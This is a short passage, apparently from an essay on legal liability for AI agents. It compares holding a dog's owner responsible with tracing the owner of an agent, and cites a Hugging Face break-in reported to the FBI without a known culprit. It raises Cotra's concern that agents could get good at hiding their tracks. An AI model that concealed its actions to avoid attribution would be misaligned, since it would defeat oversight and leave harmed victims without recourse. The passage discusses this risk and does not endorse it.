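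Holding the owner responsible also requires finding the owner. A dog's owner can usually be found, but Hugging Face reported its break-in to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. If agents become as good at hiding their tracks as Cotra fears, a victim with a strong claim for damages may not know whom to bring it against.
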